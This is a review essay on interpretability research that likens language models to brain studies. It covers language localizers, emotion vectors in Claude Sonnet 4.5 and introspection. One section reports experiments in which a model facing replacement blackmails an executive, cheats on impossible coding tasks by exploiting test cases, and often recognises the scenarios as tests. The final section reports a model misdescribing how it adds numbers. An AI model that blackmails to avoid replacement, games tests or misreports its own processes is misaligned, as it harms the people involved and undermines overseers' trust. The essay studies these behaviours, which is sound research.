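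AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. They treated each number in these outputs as a unit, comparable to a voxel. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which makes 131,072 units. For every unit, they calculated

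$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}},$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. They called the units with the highest values, up to 1 per cent of the total, the model's language network.

When tested on new materials, the selected units showed a response pattern similar to the one found in humans. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences with invented words, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

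To test whether these units matter for language tasks, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed them from ten models by setting them to zero, then ran the models on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units, with three random draws per model. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units, about 160 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the language units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1 per cent of units removed, the models still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" or something close to it.

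This is only half of a double dissociation. EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team worked, likens the effect to a stroke that severely damages language and leaves everything else intact. In their paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that a model without its language units can't understand any task presented in words, whereas people with aphasia can do arithmetic. AlKhamissi has suggested testing whether models that also process images can still identify objects after losing the ability to read.

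Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the ablation found a language network. A few units in a typical model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even slightly imprecise values for these units can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select such outliers. These units may also never normally be zero, so setting them to zero could damage the model regardless of their function.

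The point about zero is sound, but large activations alone don't produce a high $t$. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 20, so $t$ stays the same. Outliers might still have high $t$-values for other reasons, and random draws would include few of them. A better control would remove units chosen at random from those with activations as large as the language units'.

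### Theory of mind and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with the other two localizers. In three of ten models, removing the "multiple-demand" units harmed mathematical reasoning more than removing random units did. Removing the "theory of mind" units had a specific effect on questions about beliefs in four of the ten models. The theory-of-mind localizer used only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to find the network in a human brain.

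Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effect of removing the top 1 per cent of units with that of removing 15 random draws of units or the bottom 1 per cent. Removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of six benchmarks. On one set of mathematical problems, removing the bottom units lowered performance the most. Removing the mathematical units also lowered performance on three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

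The bottom units may have been a poor control. In a brain scan, a low signal usually means little activity. A model's activations can be negative, though, and a large negative value can affect later layers as much as a large positive one. If the bottom of the ranking contained units that respond much more to the control material, those units would distinguish the two conditions just as well as the top units do. A poor control doesn't explain why the random units did as much harm as the top units.

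Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used better materials. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Brain-imaging evidence suggests that people use the theory-of-mind network for both. The team wrote four localizers based on brain-imaging studies, covering beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intentions, and used GPT-5 to generate 100 items per condition. As a control, they removed the units with the smallest differences in either direction.

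In 20 models, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory-of-mind and pragmatics tasks, slightly more than removing the control units did. On the scale of the statistical model, performance fell by 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks, 0.06 more than without the control units, and by 0.30 on pragmatics tasks, 0.07 more than without the control units. If these are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a language model that scored 70 per cent on theory-of-mind tasks would fall to about 66 per cent without the control units and 64.5 per cent without the theory-of-mind units.

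The small extra effect is also not clearly specific to reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that the lesion would harm pragmatics more than basic language tasks, but their data did not clearly support this. In the models they checked, the lesion had a similar effect on entity tracking, which requires remembering which object is in which box. A false-belief story about moved keys also requires remembering where objects are. The communication localizer, which seems closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect beyond the control.

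### Separating language from reasoning

Some researchers divide linguistic ability in two, based on neuroscientists' claims about the language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal competence as the computations that people carry out in the language network, including those for grammar and word forms. Functional competence covers what people need to use language in the world, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Some neuroscientists reject this division, or think the evidence for it relies too much on brain scans.

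Hanna and colleagues tested the division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They had five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task when the rest of the model processes a misleading input. They measured how well a circuit does this by its faithfulness,

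$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the performance of the intact model, $m_C$ that of the circuit, and $m_\emptyset$ that of a model given only the misleading input. Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability 0.9 higher than "is", and the misleading input "The key on the cabinet" reverses this to −0.9. A circuit that reaches 0.63 has a faithfulness of $1.53/1.8 = 0.85$, which was the minimum they required.

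If models had one language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with each other and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. The median overlap was only slightly higher for pairs of formal tasks (0.15) than for pairs of one formal and one functional task (0.11).

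Running one task's circuit on another task gave a clearer result. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two groups. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, whether or not those 20 contribute most to performance. Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 means one grammatical circuit recovers little of the model's performance on another grammatical task, so this is weak evidence for a common language system.

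Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper division. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers. For example, Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other, and the model has to say how he feels. For each neuron in the MLPs, they calculated

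$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}.$$

The term in brackets is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two versions, and the gradient estimates how much a small change in that activation would affect the answer. A localizer measures only the difference, so it might select a neuron whose activation is 2.0 in one version and 0.5 in the other even if no later layer used it. That neuron's gradient would be zero, so its attribution would also be zero.

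Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks shared, divided by the number selected for either task. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. At these rates, two tasks with 1,000 neurons each would share about 230 neurons within a domain and about 60 across domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative version while the model did another task. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent across domains. Replacing the activations of social-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and by 2.0 per cent on tasks from other domains. For language neurons, it lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on other language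 tasks and changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks from other domains.

Unlike AlKhamissi and colleagues, Han and colleagues found dissociations in both directions, but the two studies define the "language network" differently. In six of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks, the two versions of a sentence differ in a grammatical cue, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Subtracting one version from the other removes whatever they share, including most of what the model needs to understand the sentence. So the selected neurons probably serve grammatical choices and a few other narrow abilities. A model can lose these and still understand an arithmetic word problem.

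The table compares the four studies' results for social reasoning.

| Study | Parts removed | How researchers selected them | Comparison | Effect on social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference between stories | Random units | Specific effect in 4 of 10 models |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference between stories | Random and bottom units | None beyond the controls |
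| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Layer outputs | Difference between stories, with many more stories | Least selective units | Small effect beyond the control |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Difference multiplied by gradient | Same neurons, tasks from other domains | Drop of 7.9 per cent, compared with 2.0 on the other tasks |

Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. The three localizer studies removed individual numbers from the residual stream, where a feature is usually a direction spread over many numbers. Han and colleagues removed MLP neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the answer. Model size is less likely to explain the null result of Jamaa and colleagues, who included models with up to 90 billion parameters. Scoring may also have mattered, because Jamaa and colleagues required the models to write an answer, while AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the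 probabilities of the possible answers. A damaged model may fail to write a valid answer even if it still gives the right one the highest probability.

Hanna and colleagues also measured effects on the answer, so their disagreement with Han and colleagues needs another explanation. Hanna and colleagues used smaller models and included enough of each model to do the whole task, which took roughly a quarter of its neurons. Han and colleagues based their main results on the most important thousandth of neurons, and found the same pattern with cut-offs of up to 5 per cent. Tasks could differ in their most important neurons and still share many of the others.

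The resemblance to the human brain is less certain than the separation inside the models. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains by the brain networks people are expected to use for them, but they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a scanner. As Plaut warned, two domains could use the same processes to different degrees and still dissociate. The low overlap, which researchers can observe directly in the neurons, makes this less likely, but even a 5 per cent cut-off leaves out any shared neurons with smaller effects.

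### The dead salmon

A localizer that always selects the top 1 per cent of units will find a "network" in any model, even if no unit has the property the localizer is meant to detect. Suppose none of the 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B distinguished false-belief stories from false-photograph stories. With ten stories of each kind, about 1,300 units would still have a $t$-value above 2.55 by chance, and the localizer would select them.

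In a famous example of this problem from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A standard analysis found 16 active voxels among 8,064. The threshold allowed one false positive per thousand tests, so chance alone would produce about eight. The activity disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

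*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that correcting for the number of tests solves only the easiest ones. Sparse autoencoders, probes and methods for finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Probes can succeed on these networks because a random network still passes on much of the information in its input. For example, if the word "wonderful" produces a distinctive activation, a probe can learn to associate that activation with positive reviews.

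The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to networks with the same architecture and random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ the number that score at least as well as the trained one, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048 if none matches.

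This test changed the results of three probing experiments. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews performed far above chance at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes of 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the location of places from their names in Pythia, a small model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings.

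A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The test measures only what the trained layers add, and much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word embeddings.

Random networks are less useful for checking an ablation, because a network that can't do a task has no performance to lose. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a related control. GPT-2 represents word meanings but failed their reasoning tasks, and their method found only a broad division in it between language and everything else. So shared vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the divisions between kinds of reasoning in the larger models. To check the ablation of units chosen by a theory-of-mind localizer, researchers could also remove units that distinguish cooking stories from gardening stories. If that harmed reasoning about beliefs just as much, the original result would be weak evidence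 about theory of mind.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses a problem that no statistical correction can solve. If two pathways in a network can each do a task alone, removing either one may not affect performance, and each may look like the complete explanation. Such redundancy could explain the null results for theory-of-mind units. The paper recommends using more varied interventions to distinguish between explanations, and reporting every explanation that still fits the results.

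### Generalising from one model to others

Even a sound result in one model may not hold in another. Neuroscientists usually assume that healthy human brains share a broad organisation, and they use localizers to account for small differences in position. Language models differ in architecture, size and training data, so researchers can't assume that they share a broad organisation too.

Sean Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers should state in what respect they expect a finding to generalise. Components in two models may be similar in one respect but not in others. They may do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, sit in similar layers, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar structures in the weights.

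Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, like those that supply induction heads with information. He followed them through training in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, including versions that differed only in their random starting values. The heads developed very consistently, appearing earlier and becoming stronger in larger models, but their positions were less consistent. A researcher who found such a head in one model could therefore expect to find one in another, but not necessarily in the same layer.

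By this standard, the localizer studies mostly support claims about function. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units with the same role in language in all ten models they tested, which is good evidence that the result generalises. But the ten included two versions each of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma, and related models share much of their design and perhaps their training data, so they are weaker evidence than ten unrelated models would be. The theory-of-mind effect appeared in only four of ten models. Researchers could train several copies of one model from different random starting values and apply the theory-of-mind localizer to each. If the effect appeared in only some of the copies, differences in design or training data could not explain the variation.

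## Emotion concepts and theories of emotion

Researchers who look for emotions inside a language model must first decide what would count as an emotion. Psychologists disagree about this, and four theories dominate their debate.

According to basic emotion theory, people evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own facial expression and bodily pattern. Paul Ekman, its best-known defender, listed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In 1971 he and Wallace Friesen published a study of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, some of whom had had very little contact with outsiders. Participants heard short stories and chose the photographed face that fitted each one. They mostly chose the face that Ekman and Friesen expected, but they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

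James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle. One axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other is arousal, from sleepy to highly activated. Russell used 28 words, such as "tense" and "tired". Some participants sorted them by similarity, and others rated how well each word described their current feelings. Both kinds of data gave roughly the same circle.

Anger and fear lie close together on this circle because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Appraisal theorists separate them by how a person judges the situation. When Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people in 1985 to recall experiences of 15 emotions, anger was associated with holding someone else responsible, guilt with holding oneself responsible, and fear with uncertainty about what would happen.

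In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain produces an emotion by applying a learned concept, such as "anger", to sensations from the body in a particular situation. She denies that each emotion has a fixed pattern in the face, body or brain. In 2014 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues tested three people with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of concepts. The patients sorted photographs of faces into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles, but not into separate piles for anger, fear or sadness. If Barrett is right, an emotion involves both emotion concepts and a body that supplies sensations.

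### Vectors for 171 emotion words

The most detailed study of emotion in a language model comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They worked at Anthropic on the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories, from the 50th token onwards, and averaged them. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

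$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}.$$

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary across unemotional dialogues.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, activation along the "afraid" vector rises and activation along the "calm" vector falls.

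Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. Earlier researchers had published human ratings of pleasure and arousal for 45 of the words. Positions along the first direction correlated with the pleasure ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. So the model roughly reproduces the circumplex, although more than half of the variance lies outside these two directions.

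The vectors fit Ekman's list less well. When the researchers sorted them into ten clusters, "happy", "sad" and "angry" were in separate clusters, but "afraid", "disgusted" and "surprised" shared a cluster of 41 words with "puzzled" and "embarrassed". This is weak evidence against basic emotions, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and the method divides any set of vectors into groups, even when there are no natural boundaries between them.

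### Whose emotion the vectors follow

When a user is upset, the active vectors could reflect the user's feelings, the reply the model is preparing or the situation in general. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone from the message. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive through the night without sleep. The activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those at the token just before the reply. The activations at that later token predicted the reply's emotional tone better (0.87) than those on the user's message did (0.59).

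The vectors can also represent emotions other than the speaker's. In another version of the Tylenol test, a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg. While the model processes this cheerful message, the "terrified" vector is already more active than it is with 1,000 mg, so it follows the danger rather than the user's mood. When a text describes two people with different emotions and later mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again.

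The researchers also used dialogues to separate the current speaker's emotion from the other person's. The vectors for the two were almost at right angles. They changed little depending on whether the speaker was the user or the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. Vectors from conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2" were also very similar. The model therefore seems to use the same emotion representations for its own character as for anyone else.

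The researchers also did not find a lasting emotional state in the model. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions the character hid or had no occasion to express. It was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time in four conditions and 39 per cent when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. However, the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. They conclude that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A lasting state might still exist in a form that their probes miss, or the model might instead retrieve information about the emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

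### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences. They paired each of 64 activities, such as "be trusted with something important to someone", with every other and had the model choose one from each pair. They then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher scores ($r = 0.71$), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to have lower ones ($r = -0.74$). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

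Part of this effect may come from changing how the model interprets the activity. The vectors in this experiment were half as long as a typical activation. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, a model steered at that strength wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. A model that misreads an option as something pleasant will naturally prefer it, whatever its own state.

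The experiments on misconduct used vectors about a tenth as strong, or slightly stronger than that, so this objection is weaker for them. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible, and can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated, with vectors 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

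| Behaviour | No steering | Add "desperate" | Subtract "desperate" | Add "calm" | Subtract "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10 to +10 per cent raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent. The blackmail tests used an early snapshot of the model because the final version too often identified the scenarios as tests. The results for the "calm" vector are not fully independent evidence, because it also makes the word "desperate" less likely.

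Other vectors had different effects, so the results don't come from just any disturbance to the model. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but adding a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" led to more blackmail and fewer moral reservations.

These results are hard to explain by valence and arousal alone. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and tense, yet blackmail increased both when the "desperate" vector was added and when the "nervous" vector was subtracted. An appraisal theorist could say that desperation involves having no other way out, while nervousness involves doubt about the consequences. Valence and arousal describe the main differences between the vectors, but the remaining differences also seem to affect behaviour.

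Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions". They use the term for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on those of people with an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in the brain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats these disclaimers but also calls anthropomorphic reasoning essential for understanding how the models behave.

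### Jealousy as a combination of appraisals

Shou and Guan (2026) started from appraisal theory in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, which studies the jealousy people feel when somebody outdoes them. They took two causes from the psychological literature, superiority (the other person succeeds where one has failed) and relevance (the activity matters to one's self-image). A reserve player who dreams of being the star pitcher should therefore envy the teammate who gets the position, while one who joined only for course credit should not.

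Shou and Guan found a direction for jealousy and one for each of the two causes in eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 200 pairs of matched stories per direction. They tested how well the causes predicted the activation along the jealousy direction in new stories. Both causes had clear positive weights in the middle and late layers, while a placebo, whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, had almost none. Adding or subtracting the directions for the two causes also shifted the models' jealousy ratings as predicted, while the weekday direction had little effect.

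They conclude that models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of its causes, with superiority as the trigger and relevance as a multiplier. But a sum and a multiplier are different things. The "correct" ratings in the study did not come from human participants but from a rule based on the theory:

| | Activity matters | Activity doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Other person succeeds | 5 | 2 |
| Other person fails too | 1 | 1 |

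In this rule, relevance adds 3 points if the other person succeeds and nothing otherwise. The regression that Shou and Guan used has the form

$$\text{jealousy} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{superiority} + \beta_2\,\text{relevance} + \beta_3\,\text{weekday},$$

which gives relevance the same effect in both cases. With equal numbers of all four kinds of story, the best such formula would still explain 79 per cent of the variance in the rule's ratings. So a good fit doesn't show that a model adds the causes up, and without a term for superiority times relevance, the regression can't show that it multiplies them.

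The weekday is also an easy control to pass. A harder one would vary something that affects other unpleasant emotions but not jealousy, such as how badly the narrator was injured in a game. If the jealousy direction responded to the severity of the injury, it would be tracking unpleasantness in general, much as Klein's probes for restaurant service also responded to the food.

### Guilt in simpler words

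*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that appraisals such as "unpleasantness" are no simpler than the emotions they are supposed to explain. It instead uses the linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard's theory that all concepts can be paraphrased with about 65 basic ones, called semantic primes. Guilt, for example, can be paraphrased roughly as "I did something bad; I feel bad because of this", together with a wish that it had not happened.

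Probes found 30 of the 32 primes tested in all four models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, adding up the directions for a few primes, such as "I", "do" and "bad" for guilt, raised the score of the intended emotion word by 3.73 on average. The best single appraisal raised it by 1.29, and combining as many appraisals as there were primes raised it by 2.11.

This direct comparison between two theories is useful, but it gives little support to the idea that models build emotions out of primes. A single prime did almost as well as the whole combination (3.62). In Gemma 2 9B, the combination had no more effect than a random direction. The objection to appraisals also applies to the primes, because "feel" and "bad" together are close in meaning to "unpleasantness".

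The paraphrases worked better as text. When given a paraphrase without the emotion word, the models picked the right emotion from 13 options 54 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 42 per cent for descriptions based on appraisals. This shows the models can match definitions to emotions, which a reader who had never felt guilty could also do.

### Knowledge of emotions and emotional states

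The same doubt applies to the circumplex. Much of the evidence for it comes from people's judgements about emotion words and faces, which draw on what people know about emotions. Anyone who has learned that "furious" is more intense than "annoyed" and less pleasant than "content" can place the three words correctly without feeling anything. People's writing contains this knowledge, so one would expect a model trained on that writing to arrange emotion concepts the same way.

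People can know how colour names relate to one another without seeing the colours that way. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people with red-green colour blindness to rate how similar colours were. When participants saw the colours, they rated red and green as similar. When they were given only the names, their ratings produced nearly the same colour circle as those of people with normal vision.

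Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Claude to rate emotion words for valence and arousal. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal, more strongly than the vectors did. The researchers do not find the vectors' geometry surprising, and expect that simple word embeddings might give a similar result. They treat the geometry as a check that the vectors encode something sensible about emotions.

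There is evidence that the two axes also describe people's states. In 1993 Peter Lang and colleagues showed people emotional pictures and measured their bodies' responses. People sweated more when they found a picture more arousing, and activity in their frowning and smiling muscles changed with how pleasant they found it. A model has no body to measure, so any comparable evidence has to come from its behaviour and activations.

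### What the steering experiments answer

The steering results are the best evidence that the emotion vectors do more than represent what emotion words mean. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat, while a vector that only represented the word's meaning should affect only how the model talks about desperation. In some of these runs the text showed no sign of emotion, so the vector didn't cause cheating only by making the model write in a desperate style.

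The blackmail experiment shows that the model uses its representation of desperation to decide what the Assistant does, but not that the model or the Assistant is desperate. A novelist can stay calm while making a character more desperate and having that character take bigger risks. Strengthening the "desperate" representation should lead to more blackmail whether or not the model or the Assistant is desperate, so the experiment can't settle that question.

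Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the vectors should not be dismissed as "just" character simulation, because the model acts in the world by playing a character. That argument is sound if the aim is to prevent blackmail. But psychologists usually expect an emotion to last for a while after the event, affect unrelated tasks and belong to one individual, as well as influence behaviour. The vectors are mostly short-lived and apply equally to every character. The researchers point out that a transformer can look back at earlier text and so may not need a lasting state. This is a fair reason not to insist on persistence, but it is not evidence of an emotion.

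It is also unclear how much of the unsteered model's misconduct comes from these vectors. Their natural activation varied with the rate of blackmail across six versions of the scenario, but the prompt text also differed between versions. Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail to zero, but subtracting a fixed amount may push the model past neutral towards the opposite of desperation. Ablating the direction would test more cleanly whether the model needs it to resort to blackmail.

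An experiment on people suggests how to look for something more like an emotional state in a model. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically, even though both emotions are unpleasant. Researchers could have a user threaten or insult the Assistant, then change the subject and ask it to estimate an unrelated risk. In a control condition, the model would read about the same thing happening to a fictional character. If threats and insults shifted the estimates in opposite directions only when the Assistant was the target, and ablating the "afraid" and "angry" vectors removed the shifts, the result would be hard to explain by knowledge of emotion words alone. It would not settle whether the model feels anything, because a skilled imitation of an upset person could produce the same pattern.

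## Concept injection and the psychology of introspection

Psychologists often study mental states by asking people to report them, so they need to know which reports to trust. People introspect when they observe their own mental states directly instead of inferring them from behaviour, as an outsider would. Language models also answer questions about their "thoughts", and researchers can check those answers against the models' activations.

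Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain why they did something, they mostly name a cause that seems plausible. If the explanation is false but they believe it, psychologists call it a confabulation.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everybody said it had not.

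In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later named a detergent. The pairs made them more likely to say "Tide". Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent.

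Nisbett and Wilson also drew on earlier experiments. In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill, told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, and then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. They accepted four times as much current as people who could blame such symptoms only on the shocks. Only three of the 12 people in the pill group reported blaming the pill. A typical participant said he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks.

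In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported using the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had seen a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them said the useless one had helped.

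### Observers who guessed as well as the participants

To find out where these wrong explanations come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared participants with outside observers. The participants read a woman's job application, rated her on four qualities, and said how five facts had affected each rating. The facts included her good looks and a cup of coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk. Nisbett and Bellows measured each fact's real effect by including it for only some participants. The observers, who never saw the application, read a brief description of each fact and guessed how it would affect their own judgment.

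| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both relied on shared beliefs about what influences people. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

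These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each compares averages for only five facts, and with so few points a correlation below about 0.88 is not statistically significant. Averages also can't show whether the people influenced by a fact were the ones who reported being influenced by it. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data and found evidence that participants did have some introspective access.

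*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the comparison with observers confounded, because participants can agree with observers and still have access to their own cognitive processes. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red may remember seeing it, even though any observer would give the same reason. This objection is strongest for the intelligence ratings and weaker for liking, where good access should have made the participants more accurate than the observers.

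### Reports made during a task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's accuracy depends on how researchers obtain it. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to. Someone who multiplies 14 by 6 aloud can say "60", "24" and "84" as each number comes to mind. Errors arise when researchers ask about something people never attended to, because people then have to infer an answer. Reports given after the task are also less reliable, because people forget.

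The content of a report also matters. A person who only agrees that they solved a problem using subgoals may be guessing. If they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the other evidence, they probably remember them.

The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are sensing and attending to, and that they usually know more than an observer about their own emotions and plans. They also acknowledge that their studies can't show that people are never accurate about a mental process, which would require, for example, interrupting people during the process.

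Later accounts sometimes drop these qualifications. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Nisbett and Wilson as concluding that there is enough evidence to "ignore any argument based on introspection". In the original, they say they *could* assert this, then offer a further argument instead. The claim that people cannot introspect overstates their evidence, which mainly shows that people are often wrong about what caused a judgement.

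### A model's account of how it adds

Language models can also misdescribe their own processes. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

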